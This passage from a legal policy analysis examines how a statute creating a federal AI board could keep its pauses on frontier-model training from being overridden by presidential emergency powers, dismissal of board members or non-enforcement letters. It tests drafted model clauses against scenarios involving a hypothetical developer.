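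### Whether the DPA protects a company that breaks a pause

Under section 707 of the DPA, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results directly or indirectly from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Calder resumed its run under such an order, it would have a strong defence against any fine the board imposed.

Section 707's protection applies only to a rule, regulation or order, so an informal request from the White House might not be enough. It also covers only damages and penalties, so a judge could probably still order Calder to stop. In 1996, when makers of the herbicide Agent Orange asked the government to repay their legal costs, the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives companies immunity but does not require the government to reimburse them.

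Under the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity, breaking an environmental law does not count as a violation if a power company had to do it to comply with an emergency order under section 202(c). Section 707 has no such provision, so resuming the run would still breach the pause, and the board could still ask a court to stop it.

Without a change to section 707, Calder would have a strong reason to obey the president. Wilfully refusing a priority or allocation order under the DPA is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, while section 707 might remove the penalties for breaking the pause. The board's statute should state that section 707 does not protect work the board has paused. To be fair to developers, it should also protect those that refuse a DPA order because of a pause.

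### What the energy emergency added

President Trump declared the National Energy Emergency on 20 January 2025. Its clearest effect on the DPA is on section 303, which lets the government support industry through purchases and other investments. Officials must normally justify each action, notify Congress and observe waiting periods. They must also make findings on cost and on reliance on foreign suppliers, according to Akin's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*. As Diamond noted, a president may waive these conditions during a declared emergency without meeting any further test.

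When the president waived the conditions for petroleum projects in April 2026, he cited the energy emergency in his notice in the Federal Register (2026), but he also found that action was necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence. Two months earlier, he waived the same conditions for the Pentagon's supply chains on a shortfall finding alone, in a memorandum published as *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303* (2026). A law limiting emergency declarations would therefore have left him another way to waive the conditions.

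These waivers release money and do not compel anyone to work. A president could use them to pay for Calder's computing, but not to lift its pause.

The Energy Department's orders to power plants are closer to the board's problem. The owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it on 31 May 2025, under a plan that the state's utility regulator had approved. Eight days before the closure, the department used section 202(c) to keep the plant open for 90 days. By May 2026 it had renewed the order four times, each time shortly before the previous one expired. The owner put the cost at more than $600,000 a day, according to Earthjustice, one of the groups that sued.

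*One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) shows how unusual this was. From 2020 to 2024 the department issued eight such orders, all in response to extreme weather and none lasting more than four days. Each time, a power company or grid operator had asked for help. Nobody outside the government formally requested the 2025 orders, which also covered plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado.

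On 11 September 2026 three appeals judges in Washington unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. They found that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions that the statute did not support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Judges usually avoid deciding whether a president's emergency under the NEA is real. These judges examined the department's claimed emergency because section 202(c) sets its own test and the department had to produce a record to meet it. A president's declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for an order under that section.

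That is a reason to put a detailed test in any emergency procedure for lifting a pause. But the court struck down the order more than a year after it expired in August 2025. Jones (2026) notes in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power* that the ruling left other disputes about the plant open. A run that Calder restarted under a series of 90-day orders would have finished long before such a ruling.

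### Governors and state AI laws

Governors can't suspend an act of Congress that creates a federal board, but state AI laws are more vulnerable to suspension by governors. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law creates a board that can pause training, but a federal board might rely on the information developers provide under them.

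During a state of emergency, California's governor may suspend any "regulatory statute" if strict compliance would hinder the response (Government Code, section 8571). After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom used his emergency powers to suspend environmental review and coastal permit rules for people rebuilding their homes. New York's governor may suspend any statute for up to 30 days and can renew the suspension (Executive Law, section 29-a). Both states list attacks on computer systems among the events that can justify declaring an emergency.

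Suppose hackers disabled part of California's power grid and a developer offered the state an unreleased model to help defend the grid. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before deploying it. The governor could suspend that rule, arguing that it would delay the response, and might well be right. But the suspension could risk continuing after the attack, or covering every developer instead of only the one helping.

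State legislatures have a stronger check than Congress does. In both states, the legislature can end the governor's action by concurrent resolution, which the governor cannot veto. The *Chadha* ruling does not prevent this because it applies only to the federal government. Legislators who want more protection could amend each AI law to exempt its incident-reporting rules from suspension.

A president might also be able to displace state AI laws without a governor's help. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* warns that the reasoning in the Sable opinion extends well beyond one pipeline. By that reasoning, a DPA order to deploy a model could override a state law requiring the developer to wait.

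### Naming laws or describing the effect

Naming specific laws in the board's statute gives a court something definite to apply. If the statute names the DPA, government lawyers cannot easily argue that Congress overlooked it. But a clause that names IEEPA, the DPA, ECRA and section 706 would still not cover several of the methods described here. Congress could instead forbid any official action that has the effect of lifting a pause, whatever law the official cites.

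| What the government does to Calder | Clause naming the four laws | Clause forbidding any action that lifts a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it under the DPA to resume | Covered | Covered |
| Offers it an export licence if it resumes | Covered only if the clause reaches bargains as well as orders | Probably covered |
| Labels it a supply-chain risk for obeying the pause | Not covered | Not covered, because the pause stays in force |
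| Orders it to resume under a law passed in 2030 | Not covered | Covered, unless the new law clearly overrides the clause |
| Keeps a coal plant open to power its data centre | Not covered | Probably not covered, because the effect is too remote |

The effect-based clause works better, mainly because drafters do not have to predict which statute the government will choose. It still needs a separate ban on punishing companies that comply. Drafters should keep a short list of named laws alongside it.

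The main objection to describing the prohibited effect is that almost any government decision about a developer could affect a pause indirectly. An official who approves a new power line should not have to worry about breaking the statute. Drafters could limit the clause to officials who know about the pause and take an action that requires, permits or rewards work in breach of it. The board could establish that knowledge by sending notice of every pause to the relevant departments on the day it votes.

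## Disabling a board without an emergency order

A clause that forbids officials to lift a pause works only if a board exists to impose the pause and somebody enforces it. In January 2025, without relying on a declared emergency, President Trump left a five-seat federal watchdog with one member and told the Justice Department not to enforce a law against TikTok.

### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counter-terrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. It is meant to have five members from both parties. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. President Trump removed two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, just as the chair was due to leave. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who worked part-time.

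The board needs three members to conduct business. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc explained that Williams could make statements in her own name but could not issue reports or guidance for the board. The news site The Record reported that the board also could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

The staff have kept publishing, largely because in October 2024, while the board still had a quorum, it adopted a policy for operating without one. The policy is in PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024). Williams has said it allows the release of staff reports as long as one member remains.

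In April 2026 the staff reported that section 702, the lapsed surveillance power, was one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats. Williams also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew it. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, dismissed the report as the work of a Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). But the staff have also criticized the government. In another report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct the bureau's resources.

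An advisory body can keep working with only one member because its reports are not binding. An AI board reduced to one member could still publish its concerns about Calder, but it might not be able to stop the run.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, and on 21 May the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order on 1 July. The board's statute does not limit the president's power to remove members, and the judges refused to infer a limit for a body that does not decide cases. The two men argued that their removal would deprive the board of a quorum, but the judges replied that the Supreme Court had kept removed officials of two other agencies out of office despite similar arguments.

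The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeal still seems to have been undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Felten's term had already ended, and the law let him stay for at most another year, which ran out in January 2026. Winning the appeal could therefore no longer return him to his seat.

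### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A statutory limit on removing board members would probably no longer protect the board. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot require a president to have a good reason for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling likely extends to any commission that wields executive power, which includes enforcing an act of Congress against private parties. Ordering Calder to stop training would be enforcement of this kind. The same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack. Lower courts are still applying *Slaughter*. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two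 agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports on a November hearing about removals at two more boards. A president could therefore probably dismiss every member of an AI board on the first day of a crisis, and any emergency protection that needed a member's vote would fail.

Less than two weeks after *Slaughter*, President Trump had removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that sets voluntary standards for voting machines. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that career staff could continue daily operations, but the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards.

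### How letters set aside the TikTok law

In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It took effect on 19 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores. The next day President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he repeatedly extended that order.

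The companies had good reason to want more than a public promise, because the law allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. On 30 January the department wrote to tell Apple and Google that they could continue to provide services, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Google again on 11 February, and both companies restored the app two days later.

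Bondi's legal argument is clearest in her 5 April letter to Apple, which the Justice Department (2025) later released. She began with the president's constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign policy. The president had determined that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with those duties. Bondi therefore concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe" on his core powers. She was presenting the Article II argument discussed earlier as a reading of the statute.

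On that reading, the companies had not broken the law. ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban* reported that the department also said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against them. The letters became public only on 3 July 2025, after Tony Tan, a software engineer and Google shareholder, requested them.

No court stopped any of this, mainly because the law left enforcement to the Attorney General. It required her to pursue a violation once an investigation had found one, but she could avoid that duty by finding none. Judges also rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that such decisions belong to the executive unless Congress has provided otherwise. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests, though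 it suggested that the outcome might differ if officials had abandoned enforcement entirely.

The companies and TikTok were content with the letters. Tan did sue, but according to Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, the shareholder suit sought internal records from Google's parent company about how its directors had understood the legal risk. Winning the suit would not have made the government enforce the law.

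The Justice Department could send Calder a similar letter saying that the board's statute, properly read, does not cover work the president considers vital to national security. A clause forbidding any official to permit paused work would make the letter unlawful. But if only the Justice Department could sue Calder for resuming the work, enforcing the clause would depend on the department that wrote the letter.

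### Members who stay and smaller quorums

The privacy board's statute lets a member whose term has ended stay until the Senate confirms a successor or a year passes, whichever comes first. A similar clause without the one-year limit would stop a president from emptying the AI board by nominating nobody, but it would not stop a president from dismissing the members who had stayed.

A clause that let even a dismissed member stay until the Senate confirmed a replacement would almost certainly fail in court. It would have much the same effect as a law requiring the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1926.

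A senior staff member could instead take over some duties when the last seat empties. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly remove officials appointed by agency leaders. But the Supreme Court held in 2021 that patent judges appointed by a department head could not make final decisions that no superior could review. It would therefore be safer for the staff member to preserve the board's files and notify Congress than to decide whether Calder may resume.

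The statute could also let fewer members act when seats are empty. This emergency quorum has to be in the statute itself, because the AI board's decisions would be binding and it could not safely rely on an internal policy like the privacy board's. In 2007 the National Labor Relations Board expected to lose members and delegated its powers so that the remaining two could keep deciding cases. Those two decided almost 600 cases before the Supreme Court ruled, in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), that the labor board's statute had not allowed it.

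A low quorum for every decision would be dangerous because the president could dismiss four members and keep the one most willing to let Calder continue. One member should be enough to impose a pause or defend it in court, but lifting a pause should take four votes on a board of five. The statute should base that threshold on all seats, including empty ones. If it required four-fifths of the members *in office*, one remaining member could lift every pause.

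Even then, the president could fill the board with loyal members. That takes longer than emptying it, because the Senate has to confirm them. The statute should bar temporary appointments, which would let the president avoid that delay.

If these rules let no work begin without a vote, an empty board would block harmless projects along with dangerous ones. A president hostile to AI could halt the industry by dismissing the board's five members, and senators could keep it halted by refusing to confirm replacements. Drafters could limit the damage by requiring a vote only for runs the board had already paused and for new runs above a high computing threshold. But a new danger in a smaller run would then go unchecked until somebody joined the board.

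### What Congress's audit office could take over

If no members remain, some of the board's duties could pass to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A president cannot dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, though Congress can.

That arrangement protects the GAO from the president but also limits the powers Congress can give it. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in calculating spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Court held that Congress may not put an official it can remove in charge of carrying out a law. Letting the GAO decide whether Calder may resume its run would raise the same problem.

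The GAO could still collect and report information. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's statement in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". After the board's last member left, the GAO could receive the board's files, publish a list of pauses still in force, and tell Congress if a developer appeared to be ignoring one.

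The Government Accountability Office (GAO) might have trouble getting the facts. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit over records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force because the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, lacked standing. The board's statute should give the GAO an express right to sue for the records it needs, although a court might still object to one part of the government suing another.

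The law in *Bowsher* also provided that if courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, a joint committee would put the spending cuts before Congress as a joint resolution. The Supreme Court left that backup in place. The board's statute could similarly provide that if a court finds the board unconstitutional, existing pauses continue until Congress votes on them.

### Limits on developers and who enforces them

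A limit that binds developers directly stays in force without a board. Congress could forbid anyone to resume a paused run, or to train a model above a certain computing threshold, without an approved safety case. If the president emptied the board, the prohibition would remain and Calder would have no way to get approval. But Congress would have to write technical limits into law, and they would soon need updating.

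The TikTok law also bound companies directly, but Apple and Google restored the app to their stores after the Justice Department assured them in writing that it would not seek the law's enormous penalties. They waited for those assurances before acting, which suggests that they took the risk seriously. Drafters can make such assurances less valuable by barring officials from waiving claims in advance and by stating that a promise not to enforce is no defence.

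Lawfare argues that the TikTok letters would probably not bind a later administration. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so the next president might still be able to sue. A ten-year limit would make it harder for a developer to escape penalties by waiting for the limit to expire under a friendly administration. But Calder would argue that it had relied on the Attorney General's written assurance, and judges sometimes accept such reliance as a defence. A fine in 2035 would also not undo the training of a model in 2028.

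With a private right to sue, enforcement would no longer depend on the department's cooperation. As with emergency orders, most members of the public would lack standing. The statute could address this by following the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing because the government has assigned them part of its claim. Under a similar provision, a Calder engineer who knew about an illegal run could sue for the penalty without having suffered any harm.

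The weakness is that the government can take over a False Claims Act case and dismiss it, a power the Supreme Court read broadly in 2023. If the board's statute left that power out, the president's lawyers would argue that private citizens were exercising executive power beyond his control. Justice Thomas raised that objection to False Claims Act suits in the 2023 case, and *Slaughter* strengthens it because the Court counted suing in the government's name as executive power.

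The competitor's suit described earlier would avoid that objection, because a paused rival would be suing over its own losses. The rival could ask a judge to stop Calder within days, even if the board had no members left and the Attorney General had promised Calder not to act.

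## A model set of clauses, tested on four scenarios

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on wording that Congress would have to enact. For example, a competitor can sue over a broken pause only if the board's statute allows it. The eight clauses below illustrate one way to write that wording. Nobody has introduced them in Congress, and no court has interpreted them. They assume that the rest of the statute creates a five-member board, with at most three members from one party, and lets it pause work on frontier models.

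### Forbidding an override

> Clause 1. Except under clause 3, no officer or employee of the United States, including the President, may use any power, whether or not it depends on a declared emergency, to (a) suspend, transfer or override a function of the Board, or (b) knowingly require, permit or reward work that the Board has paused. An order or assurance to the contrary is not a defense, and no officer may penalize a person for complying with the Board.

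Clause 1 restricts officials directly, like the firearms law that followed Hurricane Katrina, so it applies whichever power they cite. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* warns that courts may enforce clear wording even when the result seems unintended, so the clause includes the word "knowingly". Without it, an official who didn't know about the pause and approved a routine grant to Calder might have broken the law. The drawback of the clause is that an official with a good reason to lift a pause would have to persuade the board first.

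This clause is also the most open to constitutional challenge. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with subordinates "with whom he cannot work". Government lawyers would argue that if a president can dismiss the board's members, he can also overrule them. *Slaughter* did not decide that question. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and lists quorums and supermajority votes among the options Congress still has. The voting rules in clauses 3 and 8 are therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than the ban on overrides.

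> Clause 2. This title applies notwithstanding the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act (including section 707), the Export Control Reform Act, section 706 of the Communications Act and any other law, whenever enacted. No other law limits this title unless that law names this title and expressly overrides it.

Clause 2 names four laws and includes a catch-all for any others. The Congressional Research Service (2008) warned that a catch-all may have unforeseen consequences. For example, the board could cite this one to demand private messages from Calder's training data despite federal privacy law. A careful drafter would therefore add a short list of laws that still bind the board. The clause's second sentence is an express-reference rule like the one in the NEA. As *Dorsey* shows, such a rule guards against accidental repeal but not against a Congress that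 clearly means to override the board.

### Lifting a pause in an emergency

> Clause 3. The President may ask the Board in writing to lift a pause, stating the facts of the emergency, how the work would help and why the Board's conditions cannot be met in time. The Board shall decide within 240 hours, or within 12 hours if the request is only to use an existing model against an attack under way. The pause continues unless four members vote to lift it.

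The written finding comes from the FRONTIER Act. Letting the regulator decide follows the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, under which the nuclear regulator judges whether national defence requires a plant to operate. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends simple majorities for reversible decisions and a supermajority for resuming training after a pause. If no party may hold more than three seats, any four votes include at least one from outside the president's party.

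Getting secret intelligence to the board within 12 hours should be feasible. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Judging the evidence would take longer, and some cyberattacks do damage in minutes. The board could reduce the problem of delay by approving particular defensive uses of a model in advance.

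> Clause 4. A permission under clause 3 lapses after 24 hours unless the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and both houses' Judiciary and Intelligence Committees have received a copy. A developer that receives any other instruction to do paused work shall send that instruction to the Board and those committees within six hours, whatever its classification, and commits no offense by doing so.

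The U.S. House of Representatives named four of these committees in the FRONTIER Act. That bill allows three days for notice but attaches no consequence to missing the deadline. The lack of a consequence is also why the notice rule for dismissing inspectors general failed. The model clause adds the intelligence committees because their staff routinely handle secrets.

The first sentence covers only permissions from the board. If it also covered "orders of the President", government lawyers could argue that Congress expected presidents to issue such orders. The main risk is that a missed delivery at night could end a lawful response to an attack, so sending a copy to a secure electronic address should count as delivery.

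> Clause 5. A permission under clause 3 ends after ten days of work or use, consecutive or not, unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving it. Without that approval, no one may request the same permission again unless the facts are materially different. A new estimate of a rival's progress is not by itself a material difference.

Congress's approval is needed even when four board members have already agreed, because the president can dismiss those members and they might vote under that threat. Clause 5 adapts the approval rule in the ARTICLE ONE Act and the ban on repeat orders in the FRONTIER Act. It shortens the 30 days to ten because Calder might finish its run in 30.

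Ten days would be too short under the ARTICLE ONE Act's timetable, which gives a committee ten days before the resolution reaches the floor. The board's statute would need a faster timetable and a different rule for recesses. The U.S. House bill lets the Speaker and the Senate majority leader recall members only if both minority leaders agree, so either minority leader could prevent a vote by refusing. If Congress ran out of time, Calder would have to stop. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the company would lose time but little of its work.

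### Who could sue

> Clause 6. The Board, any member acting in its name, a developer, or a competitor whose work the Board has paused may sue to enforce this title in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia, through lawyers of its choice. The United States waives its immunity from such suits. The pause stays in force until all appeals end, and the court shall stop a breach without requiring proof of irreparable harm.

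The FRONTIER Act names the same court and has a similar rule on irreparable harm, which people seeking an urgent court order normally have to prove. But only the US Attorney General benefits from that rule. The bill's section on private firms licensed to assess models also lets state attorneys general sue, though their case must wait while the US Attorney General pursues the same violations. A board statute that added states as plaintiffs should leave out this waiting requirement, because an Attorney General who wanted Calder to continue could stall the states by filing a weak case and letting it drag on.

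Clause 6 includes the words "acting in its name" because of *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). Congress had passed a law allowing any of its members to challenge the president's new power to cancel individual spending items. Six members sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the lost power belonged to Congress as a whole, not to them personally. A board member who sued because the president ignored the board's vote could face the same objection. The clause therefore gives the claim to the board and lets any member bring it in the board's name.

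Courts have sometimes allowed one part of a government to sue another. In 1949 the Supreme Court let the United States challenge a decision of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, because there was a real dispute over railway charges. In 2011 it let an independent Virginia agency sue state officials for records about deaths and injuries in state hospitals.

However, in 2009 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, questioned whether courts should settle disputes between agencies that answer to the president. He treated independent agencies as a possible exception, but *Slaughter* has since removed much of what made them independent. The board might therefore lose its case before a judge considered the pause. A paused competitor avoids this problem because it is a private company with its own losses.

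A president could also dismiss the member who was about to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a court may keep a removed Federal Reserve governor in office during a lawsuit if she is likely to win. After *Slaughter*, a member of an AI board probably could not show that she was likely to win. In an earlier case about two other boards, the Court thought that letting a removed official keep using executive power was more harmful than keeping a wrongly removed one out of office. Because clause 6 lets any member sue, the president would have to dismiss all of them to prevent a suit by the board.

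Such a broad right to sue could be misused. A competitor could go to court mainly to slow Calder down, and a lawful permission might expire before the judge ruled.

### Cutting off the money

> Clause 7. No funds made available by this or any other Act may pay for work that the Board has paused, or for issuing or carrying out an order that this title forbids. A contractor shall certify in each claim for payment that the Board has not paused the work.

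Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly and wilfully spends money that Congress has not made available commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act deters less than the penalty suggests. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. The GAO found that the Defense Department had broken both that law and the Antideficiency Act by spending nearly $1 million on the transfer, but the Justice Department prosecuted nobody.

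Courts can enforce a spending ban when the spending directly harms the person challenging it. Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical-marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let people facing federal marijuana charges ask judges to stop their prosecutions if they had fully complied with state law. Calder could make a similar argument if officials prosecuted it for obeying a pause. People who feared the model could not make that argument, for the same reason that most challengers to the border wall failed.

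If Calder billed the government for paused work and certified under clause 7 that there was no pause, an employee could sue under the False Claims Act, although the government could still ask a court to dismiss the case.

Drafters should define "work" to exclude guarding a paused model or shutting it down safely, or the ban would stop payment for both. Supporters should also try to repeat the ban in each annual spending law, because a later one could otherwise override it. The ban matters most for a government project and would do little to stop Calder from finishing a run with its own money.

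### Keeping the board alive

> Clause 8. A member whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes office or one year passes, and no one may serve in an acting capacity. While fewer than three members remain, any one of them may impose, extend or defend a pause. If none remains, every pause continues until four members lift it or Congress does so by joint resolution.

The one-year extension comes from the privacy board's statute. Clause 8 does not try to protect members from dismissal. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the dissenting justices in *Slaughter* listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose leaders a president could now remove without cause. Hastings-Woodhouse uses that commission as the model for a board with binding authority, so copying its structure would no longer make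 the AI board independent.

Clause 8 makes dismissals less useful to a president who wants work to resume, but the burden falls on developers. If the board had only one member left, that person could pause every large training run in the country, and only Congress could lift the pauses until the Senate confirmed more members.

### Four scenarios

| What the president does | Clauses that help | What they leave open |
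|---|---|---|
| Stops the board's audits under IEEPA | 1, 2 and 6 | The president may withdraw the auditors' security clearances |
| Orders a paused run to continue under the DPA | 1, 2, 6 and 7 | The run may finish before a judge acts |
| Issues a classified directive under the Constitution alone | 1, 4 and 6, in part | No statute can remove a power that the Constitution gives the president |
| Leaves the board without a quorum | 8, and 6 for a competitor's suit | The president may appoint loyal members, and nobody can pause new work if every seat is empty |

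Suppose the board hires a London testing firm to audit Calder. The president declares an emergency over foreign theft of AI models and uses IEEPA to forbid American developers from giving foreign nationals access to the models. Calder turns the auditors away the next morning. IEEPA suits this order better than an order to resume training, because the auditors are foreign.

The order is unlawful under clause 1 because it suspends one of the board's functions. Clause 2 names IEEPA, so Calder could not rely on that law's protection for companies that follow orders in good faith. The board could ask the court to restore access and would probably lose only days or weeks of access. If one auditor really were a spy, the board could replace that person without ending the audit.

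A president could get a similar result by withdrawing the auditors' security clearances if their work required classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court linked control over such information to the president's role as commander in chief. But it said that courts usually stay out of these decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The statute could therefore give board members access to classified information because of their office, as members of Congress have, though staff and contractors would still need clearances.

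In the DPA scenario, the clauses could have some effect before anyone went to court. Without them, Calder risks prosecution if it refuses the order and may escape any fine for breaking the pause if it obeys. Clause 1 protects the company if it refuses, and clause 2 removes its immunity if it resumes. Calder's lawyers could explain this to its managers the same afternoon.

If Calder resumed anyway, the board or a paused competitor could seek a court order to stop it. A court order would probably come in time if the training run had weeks left, but not if it had only two days. In that case, the statute would depend on its penalties. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day, a month of illegal training would cost Calder $300 million, which a large developer might be willing to pay. A court should also be able to forbid Calder to use or sell the finished model.

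The government might also take over Calder's computers rather than act against the company itself. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the DPA's power to allocate resources might let the government control so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. If officials then finished Calder's model in a government project, they could argue that the board had paused only Calder. The statute should therefore apply a pause to the model and any copies, whoever holds them.

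A classified directive is harder to deal with. Suppose the president tells Calder to resume, cites only his power as commander in chief and forbids the company to tell anyone. Clause 2 does not help, because the president is not relying on any statute. Clause 1 puts the directive in Jackson's lowest category. The board would then probably win a dispute over a private training run, but it might well lose if the armed forces were using an existing model to repel an attack.

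No court would hear the case unless someone revealed the directive. Clause 4 requires Calder to report it and makes the report lawful, but the company's managers might prefer to keep it secret. An employee could report it instead if the statute protected whistleblowers, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a government project. She also suggests keeping that project's data centres off outside networks, so that even the president would have to halt a run through a designated person on site. A restart would also need someone on site, and the statute could require that person to refuse it and tell the board.

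In the last scenario, the president dismisses four members and keeps the one most willing to let Calder continue. Under clause 8, that member cannot lift the pause alone. The president could also empty seats by asking members to resign. According to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), LeBlanc and Felten received emails asking them to resign before the president removed them from the privacy board. Resignations would not lift the pause either, because lifting it takes four votes however many seats are empty.

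To restart the run lawfully, the president would need a joint resolution from Congress or enough new members to supply four votes. A friendly Senate could confirm those members within weeks. The limit of three members from one party would slow this only slightly, since a president can usually find people outside his party who agree with him. After *Slaughter*, the Senate's power to refuse nominees is the main safeguard left.

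### A narrow presidential override

Drafters who think a president must be able to act alone in an attack could add a limited override, partly modelled on nuclear regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a reactor operator depart from its licence in a national security emergency, which the president can establish by an order under a statute or the Constitution. The departure must be immediately needed to meet objectives that the national command authority (the president and the defense secretary) designates "through the Commission". The president can therefore set the objective, but the instruction goes through the nuclear regulator.

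An AI version could read:

> Clause 3A. If an attack on the United States is under way and the Board has not decided a request within 12 hours, the President may permit a stated use of an existing model for up to 72 hours by a signed order that gives the facts and reasons and is delivered through the Board. The order may not permit training, and it lapses if the committees named in clause 4 do not receive it within 24 hours. The President may issue another order for the same attack only if Congress enacts a joint resolution.

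Clause 1 would then have to list clause 3A as a second exception. The statute would also need to define an attack, because hackers probe American networks every day. The definition could require deaths or the loss of an essential service such as electricity.

Drafters are most likely to disagree about what happens when the board refuses in time. As written, clause 3A applies only when the board has not decided, so a refusal stands. Someone who believes that the Constitution gives the president the final decision during an attack would add "or has refused", which would make the board's vote advisory for three days.

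In the classified scenario, the override would give the president's lawyers a lawful option to recommend, at least for using an existing model. It would also strengthen the case against a president who went further, because Congress would have considered how much power an attack required and set a limit. But a president might ignore that limit, as the Bush administration ignored FISA's 15-day wartime limit for years.

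Seventy-two hours is also long enough to copy a model onto military networks, where officials could keep using it after the order expired. The order should therefore require them to record every copy and delete it when the time runs out, and let the board's inspectors check that they have.
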